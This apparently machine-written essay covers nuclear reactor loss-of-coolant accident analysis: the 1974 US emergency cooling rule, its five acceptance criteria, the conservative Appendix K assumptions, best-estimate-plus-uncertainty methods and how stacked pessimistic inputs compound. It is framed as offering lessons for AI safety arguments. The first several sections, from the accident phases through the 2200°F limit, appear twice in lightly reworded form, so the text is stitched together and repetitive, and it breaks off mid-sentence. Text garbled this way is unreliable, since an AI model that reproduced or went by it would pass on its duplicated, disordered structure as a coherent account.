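# Conservative and best-estimate-plus-uncertainty safety analysis of nuclear reactors, and what it offers AI safety arguments

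## The loss-of-coolant accident and the limits an analysis must meet

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a break in a nuclear reactor's cooling circuit that drains water from the core. The rupture of a main pipe is called a large-break LOCA. Most of the world's power reactors are pressurized water reactors, in which pumps push water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure past tens of thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding, that hold uranium fuel pellets. Fission stops almost at once when the water is lost, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. This heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power, fades slowly, and can melt the core if it isn't removed. Every such plant therefore has an emergency core cooling system (ECCS), made up of pumps and pressurized tanks that put water back after a break.

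Plant owners can't test the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) of a working power station by breaking its main coolant pipe, so the case for the system rests on calculation, checked against experiments on smaller or partial models. A US plant owner must run an evaluation model (the computer code, inputs and assumptions used in the licensing calculation) and show that the results stay within regulatory limits called acceptance criteria. From 1974 the rules required owners to do this by combining pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988 they have also allowed realistic models, provided the owner quantifies the uncertainty of the result. Reactor engineers and regulators have thus dealt for half a century with the problem of showing safety without a full-scale test, and AI developers face a related problem when they argue from a few test runs that a system is acceptably safe.

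### Blowdown, refill and reflood

For a demanding case, analysts usually assume a clean break in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return cooled water to the reactor vessel. In the first phase, blowdown, the pressure collapses within some tens of seconds as water flashes to steam and escapes through the break. The chain reaction dies away because it needs water to slow its neutrons. But the fuel still holds heat from normal operation, when a pellet is far hotter at its centre than at its surface. When the coolant flow falters, this heat spreads into the cladding, whose temperature rises quickly to a first peak. The steam and water still flowing through the core then remove some of the heat.

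Refill begins when the emergency water reaches the vessel. Tanks pressurized with nitrogen discharge by themselves once the pressure has dropped far enough. Their water must flow down the gap between the vessel wall and the core to reach the bottom of the vessel, but rising steam can sweep much of it out through the break, which engineers call ECCS bypass. Until the bottom of the vessel is full, the core sits in steam that removes little heat, and decay heat raises the cladding temperature again.

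In reflood, water rises into the core from below. Boiling at the waterline throws steam and droplets upward, which cool the cladding above before the water arrives. But the steam has to escape through the rest of the circuit, and its back-pressure slows the rising water, an effect called steam binding. Meanwhile, hot zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, releases hydrogen and turns the metal into brittle oxide. Some cladding tubes may balloon and burst. Eventually the cladding cools enough for the vapour film around it to collapse, and water touches the metal. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) gives the temperature at which this happens as 475 to 600°C (about 890 to 1110°F) for oxidized cladding flooded from below. The sudden quench can shatter a tube if oxidation has made it brittle enough.

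Which phase produces the highest temperature depends on the plant and the calculation. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, calculated a cold-leg break in a four-loop Westinghouse plant and found an average peak of 1272°F during blowdown and 994°F late in reflood. In their upper estimates, late reflood was slightly hotter than blowdown, at 1572°F compared with 1557°F, because the uncertainty grows as the accident goes on.

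### From the Semiscale tests to the 1974 rule

Until the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, treated the containment building as the last independent barrier against a release of radiation. A task force reported in 1967 that a melting core could breach it. That made the ECCS much more important, but there was very little experimental evidence that it worked.

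The first evidence about emergency cooling came in early 1971, from tests at a small facility in Idaho called Semiscale. Experimenters heated a nine-inch simulated core electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant bypassed the core and left through the break, according to *Seventies*, an unsigned web history of reactor safety. The result showed that nobody could be sure emergency cooling would work in a power reactor, though it did not show that it would fail, because Semiscale was arguably a poor imitation of one.

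The AEC issued an interim policy in June 1971 that limited cladding temperature to 2300°F. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the policy inadequate, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of their reservations. The licensing board announced that it lacked the information to approve new applications. So the AEC held a public hearing on the rule. The hearing opened in early 1972, took 135 days spread over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The commissioners gave their decision in December 1973, and the rule followed in January 1974.

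### The five acceptance criteria

The rule, section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets five criteria:

1. The calculated peak cladding temperature (PCT), the highest temperature the cladding reaches anywhere, may not exceed 2200°F (1204°C).
2. Calculated oxidation may nowhere exceed 17 percent of the cladding's thickness before oxidation. Where the calculation predicts that a tube bursts, its inner surface counts too.
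3. The calculated hydrogen may not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
4. Calculated changes in the core's geometry must leave it amenable to cooling.
5. After the ECCS has done its first work, the core must stay at an acceptably low temperature, with its decay heat removed, for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

The other criteria mostly serve to preserve coolable geometry. The 1967 task force had asked for a core that stays in place and essentially intact, since water cannot reliably cool a heap of fragments. It is very hard to calculate whether a damaged core would still let water through, but easier to calculate whether its cladding would stay ductile, and ductile tubes do not shatter. The temperature and oxidation limits therefore stand in for coolable geometry, and the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over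 the AEC's regulatory work) calls them embrittlement criteria. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues argue in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* (2026) that the rule kept coolable geometry as a separate criterion partly to guard against unforeseen failure modes. That precaution matters because the tests behind the numerical limits used fresh cladding and missed problems that later work on highly irradiated fuel found.

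One reactor vendor, Combustion Engineering, thought the hydrogen limit was redundant because limits on the hottest spot already protect the cladding. The AEC's staff kept the limit, reasoning that vendors were flattening the distribution of power across the core, which would put more of the cladding at high temperature and could produce more hydrogen even with the hottest spot unchanged.

### Why the limit fell from 2300°F to 2200°F

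The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) conceded that 2300°F would be low enough to prevent melting and to limit the energy released by the reaction with steam. The lower figure was instead based on tests that squeezed small rings of metal.

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, D. O. Hobson oxidized cladding tubes in steam, quenched them in water, cut rings from them and compressed the rings, some slowly and some by impact. Oxidized cladding has oxide on the outside, then a layer of brittle, oxygen-rich metal, then an inner layer of metal that normally stays ductile. For tubes oxidized at up to 2200°F, the thickness of the inner layer predicted quite well whether a ring would bend or snap. At 2400°F this relation no longer held. Six samples had spent only two minutes at that temperature, and the inner layer still made up more than 65 percent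 of the wall in each, but all six broke with no ductility. Zirconium dissolves more oxygen when it is hotter, and above about 0.7 percent oxygen by weight the inner layer also becomes brittle near room temperature. A limit on the amount of oxidation could not prevent this, so the staff wanted a limit on temperature as well.

The industry disagreed and proposed limits ranging from General Electric's 2300°F to Westinghouse's 2700°F. Babcock & Wilcox, another vendor, argued that the Oak Ridge samples had been hotter than reported and that a shortage of steam at their surface had distorted the reaction. The staff saw some validity in both points but concluded that if the data above 2200°F were doubtful, that was a reason to stay below that temperature. Vendors also pointed to tubes that had survived quenching. The commissioners found those results reassuring but would not license plants on them,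 because they did not believe anyone could list all the forces that would act on a fuel rod in a real accident. The soundest part of the 1973 reasoning seems to me to be that ductility protects against forces nobody has calculated.

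## The loss-of-coolant accident and the limits an analysis must meet

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a break in a nuclear reactor's cooling circuit that drains water from the core. If a main pipe ruptures, the accident is called a large-break LOCA. Most of the world's power reactors are pressurized water reactors, in which pumps push water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure past tens of thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding, that are packed with uranium fuel pellets. Fission stops almost at once when the water is lost, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. This heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power and falls slowly, and it can melt the core if it is not removed. Every pressurized water reactor therefore has an emergency core cooling system (ECCS), the pumps and pressurized tanks that put water back after a break.

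No one tests an emergency core cooling system by cutting the main pipe of a working power station. The evidence that the system would work comes from calculations, checked against experiments on smaller or partial models. A US plant owner must run an evaluation model (the computer code, inputs and assumptions that together produce the licensing calculation) and show that the results stay within regulatory limits, called the acceptance criteria. From 1974, the rules required owners to combine pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988, they have also allowed realistic models, provided the owner quantifies the uncertainty of the result. Regulators and plant owners therefore have half a century of experience in judging safety without testing the accident itself, and AI developers face a related difficulty when they argue from a few test runs that a system is acceptably safe.

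### Blowdown, refill and reflood

Analysts usually take a clean break in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return cooled water to the reactor vessel, as their hard case. During blowdown, which lasts some tens of seconds, the pressure collapses as water flashes to steam and escapes through the break. Fission dies away, since the chain reaction needs water to slow its neutrons, but the heat already stored in the fuel remains a problem. In normal operation a fuel pellet is far hotter at its centre than at its surface. When the coolant flow drops, the stored heat spreads outward into the cladding, whose temperature rises rapidly to an early peak. The steam and water still flowing through the core then remove some of the heat.

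Refill begins when the emergency water reaches the vessel. Tanks pressurized with nitrogen discharge automatically once the pressure in the circuit has dropped far enough. Their water has to run down the gap between the vessel wall and the core to the bottom of the vessel, against rising steam that can sweep much of it out through the break. Engineers call this ECCS bypass. Until the bottom of the vessel is full, the core sits in steam that removes little heat, so decay heat drives the cladding temperature up again.

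In reflood, water rises into the core from below. Boiling at the waterline sends up steam and droplets, which cool the cladding above before the water reaches it. But the steam must escape through the rest of the circuit, and its back-pressure slows the rising water, which is called steam binding. Meanwhile, the hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases heat and hydrogen and turns the metal into brittle oxide. Some tubes may balloon and burst. Once the cladding cools enough, the vapour film around it collapses and water touches the metal. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) reports that this happens at 475 to 600°C (about 890 to 1110°F) for oxidized cladding flooded from below. The sudden quench can shatter a tube if oxidation has made it brittle enough.

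The phase with the highest temperature depends on the plant and the calculation. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, calculated a cold-leg break in a four-loop Westinghouse plant and found an average peak of 1272°F during blowdown and 994°F late in reflood. Their upper estimate was slightly higher for late reflood (1572°F) than for blowdown (1557°F), because the uncertainty grows as the accident goes on.

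### From the Semiscale tests to the 1974 rule

Until the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, treated the containment building as the last independent barrier against a release of radiation. In 1967 a task force reported that a melting core could breach it. This finding made the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) much more important, but there was very little experimental evidence that the system worked.

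In early 1971, experimenters at a small Idaho facility called Semiscale electrically heated a nine-inch simulated core, let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of that coolant bypassed the core and left through the break, according to *Seventies*, an unsigned web history of reactor safety. The result did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a power reactor, since Semiscale was arguably a poor imitation of one, but it did show that nobody could be sure the cooling would work.

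The AEC issued an interim policy in June 1971, with a cladding temperature limit of 2300°F. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, attacked it as inadequate, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of their reservations. The licensing board announced that it lacked the information to approve new applications. So the AEC opened a public hearing on the rule in early 1972. The hearing took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The commissioners decided in December 1973, and the rule followed in January 1974.

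### The five acceptance criteria

The rule, section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets five criteria:

1. The calculated peak cladding temperature (PCT), the highest temperature the cladding reaches anywhere, may not exceed 2200°F (1204°C).
2. Calculated oxidation may nowhere exceed 17 percent of the cladding's thickness before oxidation. Where the calculation predicts that a tube bursts, its inner surface counts too.
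3. The calculated hydrogen may not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
4. Calculated changes in the core's geometry must leave it amenable to cooling.
5. After the ECCS has done its initial work, the core must stay at an acceptably low temperature, and the plant must keep removing decay heat for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

The underlying aim is coolable geometry, meaning a core that keeps a shape water can cool. The 1967 task force had asked for a core that stays in place and essentially intact, since water cannot reliably cool a heap of fragments. It is very hard to calculate whether a damaged core would still let water through, but easier to calculate whether its cladding would stay ductile, and ductile tubes do not shatter. The temperature and oxidation limits therefore stand in for coolable geometry, and the NRC (the Nuclear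 Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work) calls them embrittlement criteria. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026) argue in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* that the rule names coolable geometry separately partly to guard against unforeseen failure modes. The precaution was sensible, because the tests behind the numerical limits used fresh cladding and missed problems that later work on highly irradiated fuel found.

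The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) kept the hydrogen limit, although one reactor vendor, Combustion Engineering, considered it redundant because limits on the hottest spot already protect the cladding. Vendors had been evening out the power across the core, and the staff reasoned that this puts more of the cladding at high temperature and could produce more hydrogen even with the hottest spot unchanged.

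### Why the limit fell from 2300°F to 2200°F

The 2200°F limit came from tests that squeezed small metal rings, not from the need to prevent melting. The Atomic Energy Commission staff conceded that 2300°F would be low enough to prevent melting and to limit the energy from the reaction with steam.

D. O. Hobson at Oak Ridge National Laboratory oxidized cladding tubes in steam, quenched them in water, cut rings from them and compressed the rings, some slowly and some by impact. Oxidized cladding has oxide at the surface, then brittle oxygen-rich metal, then an inner layer that normally stays ductile. For tubes oxidized at up to 2200°F, the thickness of this inner layer predicted quite well whether a ring would bend or snap. The relation did not hold at 2400°F. Six samples oxidized for only two minutes at that temperature broke with no ductility, although the supposedly ductile layer still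 made up more than 65 percent of the wall in each. Hotter zirconium dissolves more oxygen, and above about 0.7 percent oxygen by weight the inner layer also becomes brittle near room temperature. A limit on the amount of oxidation could not prevent this, so the staff also wanted a stricter limit on temperature.

The industry disagreed and proposed higher limits, from General Electric's 2300°F to Westinghouse's 2700°F. Babcock & Wilcox, another vendor, argued that the Oak Ridge samples had been hotter than reported and that a shortage of steam had distorted the reaction. The staff saw some validity in both points but concluded that doubtful data above 2200°F were a reason to stay below that temperature. Vendors also pointed to tubes that had survived quenching. The commissioners found those results reassuring but would not license plants on that basis, because they did not believe anyone could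 anticipate all the stresses on a fuel rod in a real accident. The soundest part of the 1973 reasoning is that ductility helps a rod withstand forces nobody has calculated.

The 17 percent limit came from the same ring tests, together with quench experiments, in which samples below 17 percent oxidation held up well. But the staff had calculated that percentage with the Baker-Just equation, a formula for the steam reaction that overstates oxidation at high temperatures. Hache and Chung point out that a more accurate equation would have given a threshold below 17 percent from the same tests. The limit therefore belongs with the Baker-Just equation, and an analyst who switches to a realistic formula but keeps the 17 percent limit loses some protection while still complying with it.

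### Two approaches

A conservative analysis sets uncertain inputs and models to unfavourable values and reports one result, with no stated probability. Appendix K to Part 50 of the regulations prescribes the assumptions, for example decay heat 20 percent above the standard estimate of the day. The method is attractive because nobody needs to know how the accident would really go, as long as the calculated result is worse than reality, but nobody can say how much worse it is. At the hearing, the Consolidated National Intervenors, who spoke for critics of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), asked whether changing the inputs within their range of uncertainty could turn an acceptable result into an unacceptable one. The AEC staff replied that the question had no answer in that form. They said that separate conservatisms do not simply add up, and that one can measure total uncertainty only from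 a realistic calculation.

Best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU) starts from that realistic calculation, using models meant to match what would happen. The analyst then works out how uncertain the result is and accounts for that uncertainty when comparing it with the limit. Today the value compared is usually a 95/95 tolerance limit, which, with 95 percent confidence, is at least as high as 95 percent of the possible results. Nobody could have done this credibly in 1973. *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US*, by researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the NRC, credits the experiments of the late 1970s and early 1980s with making realistic models possible, which then showed how conservative Appendix K was. The 1988 rule kept all five acceptance criteria and let owners choose either approach.

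### A break that has already happened

Both approaches are forms of deterministic safety analysis, in which the analyst assumes an accident, calculates its consequences and compares them with a limit. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be. The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led for the AEC, pioneered this method in the 1970s. It used fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

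The intervenors complained that the hearing had excluded the causes and likelihood of a LOCA. The Atomic Energy Commission staff answered that the ECCS rule assumes a break and tests only whether the ECCS can control it. They also thought a sudden, complete break highly improbable, because none had ever occurred in piping of that class and a leak would probably give warning. They therefore considered it already conservative to require protection against such a break.

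When a BEPU result leaves a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit, that means 5 percent of large breaks. If, for illustration, a reactor suffered such a break once in 100,000 years of operation, the chance of a break that also exceeds the limit would be one in two million per year. The NRC reasoned similarly when it published the revised rule in the Federal Register (1988), judging that a large break is so unlikely that the choice of method has little effect on public risk. But because large breaks are so rare, decades of safe operation provide almost no test of whether the calculations are right.

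### Calculated and real margin

The calculated margin is the distance between the licensing result and the acceptance criterion, while the real margin is the distance between what would happen in the accident and the condition in which the core could no longer be cooled. Either can change without the other, though the two are easily confused.

Suppose a plant's conservative calculation gives a PCT of 2150°F, the cladding would really reach 1000°F, and the core would stop being coolable at 2500°F. (A single temperature is a simplification, since oxidation matters too.) The owner switches to a realistic model and gets an upper value of 1570°F, close to the figure that Boyack and colleagues calculated. The owner then raises the reactor's power until the licensing result is back at 2150°F, which also raises the true temperature by 580°F. All these numbers are invented except the 1570°F.

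| | Licensing result | Calculated margin to 2200°F | True temperature | Real margin to 2500°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative model | 2150°F | 50°F | 1000°F | 1500°F |
| Realistic model, same plant | 1570°F | 630°F | 1000°F | 1500°F |
| Realistic model, higher power | 2150°F | 50°F | 1580°F | 920°F |

Changing the model adds 580°F of calculated margin but makes the plant no safer. The power increase then brings the calculated margin back to its original 50°F and uses up more than a third of the real margin. That may be a reasonable trade if the real margin was as large as everyone believed.

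Nobody knows the real margin exactly, because both of its ends are uncertain. The Atomic Energy Commission staff believed the 2200°F limit was conservative by several hundred degrees, citing test bundles that had reached 2900°F and remained coolable. But Hache and Chung describe a rod from a later reactor test that broke into pieces after exposure to an equivalent temperature of about 1262°C (2304°F), with only about 12 percent oxidation.

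## The assumptions Appendix K required

The first part of Appendix K sets out the features of an acceptable evaluation model, about 40 by the NRC's count, and the second part lists the documents an owner must supply. As of August 2026, *Appendix K to Part 50* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still prescribed a draft decay-heat standard from 1971 and an oxidation equation from 1962. Most of the rule's pessimistic assumptions either add heat to the fuel or keep water from removing it.

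### Heat in the fuel

The analyst must assume that the reactor had been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power, with the highest peaking factor that the plant's operating limits allow. The peaking factor is the ratio of the power at the hottest spot to the core average. A real reactor would more likely be at or just below its licensed power, with the hottest spot somewhat below its limit. The assumption raises PCT because the pellets hold more heat when the pipe breaks and the fission products give off more decay heat afterwards.

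Under the rule, the extra 2 percent is an allowance for instrumentation error. The original wording, quoted in NRC (1999), was "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", so the allowance may have covered other things too. Nobody seems to have written down where the number came from. *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, by the industry trade association NEI, quotes the NRC as finding no explicit basis for it in the 1974 record. Owners may now use a smaller allowance if they can justify it.

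Analysts must also calculate the stored heat for the stage of the fuel's life that gives the hottest cladding. The gas-filled gap between pellet and cladding conducts heat poorly, so a wider gap means a hotter pellet. When the AEC announced the rule in the Federal Register in January 1974, it called the resulting stored heat possible but unlikely. A pipe could break at that stage of the fuel's life, so the assumption does not necessarily provide a margin over the extreme condition, as the AEC admitted.

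For decay heat, the analyst multiplies the American Nuclear Society's 1971 draft standard by 1.2 and assumes that the reactor has been running for an infinite time. Infinite operation lets every fission product build up to its maximum, but real fuel does not stay in the core long enough for all of them to do so. The AEC regarded the added 20 percent as the upper limit of the uncertainty, and thought that assuming infinite operation at 102 percent power probably added another 5 to 15 percent. Together, the two assumptions put the heat from fission products 26 to 38 percent above the standard's value for a normal operating history. This raises PCT most during refill and reflood, when decay heat is the main source of heat.

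The analyst must use the Baker-Just equation to calculate how fast hot cladding reacts with steam. The analyst must also assume that steam never runs short, and that after a tube bursts its inner surface reacts too, for at least 1.5 inches on either side of the rupture. These assumptions increase the calculated heat, oxide and hydrogen. Rohatgi, Saha and Chexal, in *Considerations for Realistic ECCS Evaluation Methodology for LWRs*, a mid-1980s comparison of Appendix K with newer models, cite a licensing calculation in which a more accurate equation, Cathcart-Pawel, lowered PCT by 63°F with everything else unchanged. They add that the reduction would be smaller in a calculation with lower temperatures, since the reaction only becomes significant above about 1600°F. Baker-Just is therefore most conservative in its effect on PCT when the other assumptions have already made the cladding very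 hot.

### From the break to the end of blowdown

The owner must analyse a range of breaks, up to an instantaneous double-ended break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, as well as lengthwise splits. Once the escaping fluid is a mixture of steam and water, the analyst calculates its flow with the Moody model, a 1965 formula for the maximum rate at which such a mixture can discharge. The real flow might be lower, so the analyst repeats the calculation with at least three discharge coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0, which scale the break area. If a lower coefficient would make the cladding even hotter, the analyst keeps lowering it until the calculated cladding temperature reaches its maximum.

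A search is necessary because nobody can tell in advance which break flow is worst. A large break flow empties the vessel faster, but the cladding temperature also depends on when water stops moving through the core. In the first seconds, the break can draw more water than the unbroken pipes deliver, so the flow at the core inlet stalls and reverses, then recovers when the break flow falls. The choice of break can only raise the reported PCT, since the owner has to report the worst case. However, an earlier study that Rohatgi and colleagues cite ranked the break-flow model only tenth among the influences on PCT in blowdown, while core power, the peaking factor and gap conductance were all in the top seven.

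The rule on ECCS bypass is simpler and stricter. For a cold-leg break, the analyst must treat as lost all the emergency water injected into the inlet pipes or vessel until bypass ends, although the Semiscale tests lost only about 90 percent. The owner must justify when bypass ends, for example by calculating when the steam becomes too slow to carry droplets upward. The Atomic Energy Commission staff explained that this assumption leaves less water in the vessel at the end of blowdown, which delays reflood and slows its start. The cladding then heats up for longer, so its later temperature peak is higher.

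Appendix K also restricts when a calculation may assume nucleate boiling, in which liquid touches the metal and bubbles carry heat away efficiently. Above a certain heat flow, the critical heat flux, a film of vapour separates the water from the metal and cooling worsens sharply. Once the calculation predicts that this has happened at some point on a rod, it may not assume nucleate boiling there again during blowdown, even if the calculated conditions would justify it. In the realistic simulations that Rohatgi and colleagues describe, flow into the core recovers after two or three seconds and can rewet some or all of the cladding. Appendix K excludes this cooling, so in its calculations more of the original heat remains in the fuel when refill begins. The AEC knew in 1974 that blowdown probably removed more heat than its rule allowed, but said there was not yet an accepted way to calculate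 how much.

### Refill, reflood and the failed component

During reflood, the cooling an analyst may assume depends on how fast the water rises. At one inch per second or more, the analyst may use heat-transfer rates from experiments such as FLECHT, a Westinghouse programme that flooded full-length heated rods. Below one inch per second, and throughout refill, the analyst must assume cooling by steam alone and account for any swollen cladding that blocks the steam's path. Real steam carries droplets that remove a good deal of heat, so the restriction raises the calculated PCT. It also creates an artificial step, because a small change in the flooding rate can switch the calculation from one kind of cooling to the other. Rohatgi and colleagues saw no need for the distinction in a realistic model.

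Other requirements slow the water in the calculation by making it harder for steam to leave. While the pressurized tanks discharge into the unbroken pipes, the analyst must assume that no steam flows through those pipes, unless the owner has experimental evidence for another value. The analyst must also assume that the pump impellers have locked if that gives a higher PCT than letting them turn freely. Combustion Engineering thought the staff's treatment of the pumps was too conservative. The staff replied that nobody knew how fast the pumps would be turning at the end of blowdown, and kept the locked-rotor assumption because there were no acceptable tests.

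The same estimate of containment pressure can be pessimistic for one safety question and optimistic for another. An engineer who checks whether the containment building is strong enough assumes a high pressure inside it. Low pressure is worse for core cooling, because thinner steam takes up more room and escapes less easily, so Appendix K requires engineers to use a low estimate and assume that every pressure-reducing system works. The AEC staff made the general point in 1973 that what is favourable for one purpose can be unfavourable for another.

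The single-failure assumption requires the owner to find the most damaging way one component of the ECCS could fail and credit only the equipment that still works. In a plant with two trains (duplicate sets of pumps and pipes), this may mean assuming that one is lost. Less water then reaches the core, so reflood is slower and PCT rises. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that this failure, together with the assumption that the main coolant pumps lose power, moves the highest temperature from blowdown to reflood. The calculation then becomes sensitive to different factors, including decay heat, the reaction with steam and the flow of water down the side of the vessel.

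### Required, acceptable and added

An owner who uses an Appendix K model must apply the 1.2 multiplier, use the Baker-Just equation and subtract bypassed water. Other entries in the appendix are acceptable options, not requirements. For critical heat flux, the appendix lists six formulas based on steady-state tests, but the owner may use others that rest on appropriate data. Some requirements are not pessimistic. For example, the friction of water and steam in the pipes must vary realistically, unless the owner can show that a different model is at least as conservative.

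The 1974 list of acceptable formulas included one that was not always conservative, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation for heat transfer through a vapour film. Later research found that it overstates cooling under some conditions, which can make the calculated cladding temperature too low. The NRC took it off the list in 1988 but let owners of approved models keep using it until they made changes that lowered the calculated PCT by 50°F or more. That year's Federal Register notice justified this by comparing the approved models with the NRC's own realistic codes. The comparison showed that the models were very conservative overall, even with the faulty formula. The decision was reasonable, but the NRC needed realistic calculations to make it, because the Appendix K results alone could not show whether the other assumptions were conservative enough to offset the error.

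Vendors also added pessimistic assumptions of their own, and according to the 1988 notice, approved models were more pessimistic than Appendix K required. Some of this pessimism came from the choice of plant data. Kessler and Fader (1977), who worked with Combustion Engineering's models, describe a licensing calculation that used bounding values for the physical properties of the containment building and for the condensation of steam on its walls. Appendix K requires a conservative containment pressure but does not specify these values. An owner could in principle replace such assumptions with better-supported ones without a change in the law, but could not replace the 1.2 multiplier that way.

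### How pessimistic inputs compound

Moderately pessimistic inputs can combine to give a very pessimistic result. Suppose, as a simple model, that PCT is the sum of k independent, normally distributed contributions, each with standard deviation σ. If the analyst sets each contribution at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645σ above its mean, the total is 1.645kσ above its own mean.

Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is √k × σ rather than kσ. The stacked result is 1.645kσ above the mean, which equals 1.645√k standard deviations of the total.

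| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Standard deviations above the mean | Percentile of the result | Chance of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 | 4.65 | 99.9998th | about 1 in 600,000 |

If each of four inputs has a standard deviation of 50°F in its effect on PCT, setting all four at their 95th percentiles adds 329°F to the average result. The true 95th percentile of PCT is only about 165°F above the average. The analyst therefore gets far more than 95 percent protection without having chosen that level.

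Real LOCA inputs do not fit this arithmetic exactly. Some have more influence than others, and if one dominates, the others add little. With standard deviations of 100, 20, 20 and 20°F, the stacked result is at about the 99.4th percentile instead of the 99.95th. Some inputs are also correlated. For example, a rod that runs at high power has more stored heat and more decay heat. If all the inputs were perfectly correlated, the stacked result would be only at the 95th percentile. The effects also do not simply add. The steam reaction speeds up as the cladding gets hotter, so two pessimistic assumptions together can raise PCT by more than the sum of their separate effects, while an assumption that affects only reflood does not change PCT if the peak occurs during blowdown.

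The more basic difficulty is that most Appendix K values are not percentiles of a distribution. The instruction to subtract all the water is not based on a distribution of bypass losses, and a pump failure is an event rather than a value drawn from a distribution. The example explains why engineers expected the total to be very conservative, but it gives no way to assign a probability to an Appendix K result.

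### The case for prescribed assumptions

This was less of a drawback for a regulator in 1973 than it sounds, because the calculated outcome only had to be worse than the real one. The AEC staff did consider probability, and said the assumptions should make the chance of a worse real outcome acceptably low. But they also said much work remained before anyone knew the distribution of possible accidents well. A rule that required a probability would have made reactor owners defend a number that nobody could yet calculate credibly.

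Prescribed assumptions gave reviewers something to check. They could see whether an owner had used the 1.2 multiplier without having to settle how uncertain decay heat was, and a vendor could not win a more favourable multiplier by arguing better than its competitors. The search over breaks and power distributions takes many runs, but the safety case rests on the worst run, which another analyst can repeat. Owners must describe their equations and parameter values, supply the complete computer program if the NRC asks for it, and show that the results do not depend on how finely the program divides space and time. They must also study how sensitive the results are and compare predictions with experiments where practicable. The AEC staff wanted the program listings on file so they could confirm that the code behind a licensing result was the one they had approved. Under the original appendix,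 a model change that moved the calculated cladding temperature by more than 20°F counted as significant.

Kessler and Fader wrote in 1977 that no quantitative assessment of the licensing model's conservatism was available. Later comparisons put the conservatism at hundreds of degrees. One critic of the 1988 revision argued that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC answered that they had served the public well in 1974, when uncertainty was great, but that keeping an unnecessary margin could use up resources that would improve safety more elsewhere.

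The critic would have been right if Appendix K had only cost money, but it also distorts the sequence of events. It lets an analyst leave the bypassed water in the vessel during blowdown and delete it afterwards, which could not happen in a real accident. An engineer who designs to such a calculation may improve the calculated result without improving the plant. And if the pressurized tanks injected their water earlier, the owner would get no credit for any that arrived during bypass, even if some of it would really have reached the core. The NRC acknowledged in 1988 that its existing methods might lead to less than optimal cooling systems and operating procedures. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it had already called on the industry to make its models of small breaks more realistic, because small breaks are more likely than the rupture of a main pipe.

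## How far the conservative model overstated temperatures

In 1977, three years after the rule took effect, engineers at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory estimated how much the pessimistic assumptions raised the calculated temperature. Boyack and colleagues describe the method. The engineers ran a calculation with licensing assumptions, then removed five of them in turn, recalculating the accident after each step. The first three concerned the steam reaction, decay heat and ECCS bypass, in that order. The last two concerned water that steam carries into the upper plenum, the space above the core. Some of this water separates from the steam and can fall back into the core. If a calculation instead sends it on to the steam generators, it boils there and adds to steam binding. Removing all five assumptions lowered the calculated PCT in reflood by about 700°F (390 K).

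The blowdown peak hardly changed, because it comes mainly from heat stored in the pellets before the break, and none of the five assumptions affects that heat. Decay heat and the steam reaction have had only seconds to add heat by then, and the other three assumptions matter mostly later. The 700°F margin therefore applies only to reflood.

The order in which an analyst removes the assumptions matters because they reinforce one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calculation gives 2150°F with both the Baker-Just equation and the extra decay heat, and 1800°F with neither. Replacing Baker-Just first might lower the result by 60°F, and using normal decay heat would then lower it by another 290°F. In the opposite order, decay heat would account for 340°F and Baker-Just for only 10°F, because the steam reaction is slow in cladding that is already cooler. The Idaho engineers removed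 the steam reaction first, while the cladding was hottest, so they probably attributed more of the reduction to it than they would have if they had removed it last. An owner cannot take one assumption's share from such a study and subtract it from another plant's result.

### Margins calculated for whole plants

Kessler and Fader relaxed many more assumptions at once for System 80, a Combustion Engineering plant design. They first set the core's peak power so that the Appendix K model gave a PCT of about 2200°F. Then they kept that power and made the accident more realistic. They dropped the clean double-ended break and the extra 20 percent of decay heat. Outside power still failed when the pipe broke, but the diesel generators started normally and all the emergency pumps worked. The main coolant pumps drew power from the slowing turbine generator during blowdown and then coasted instead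 of locking.

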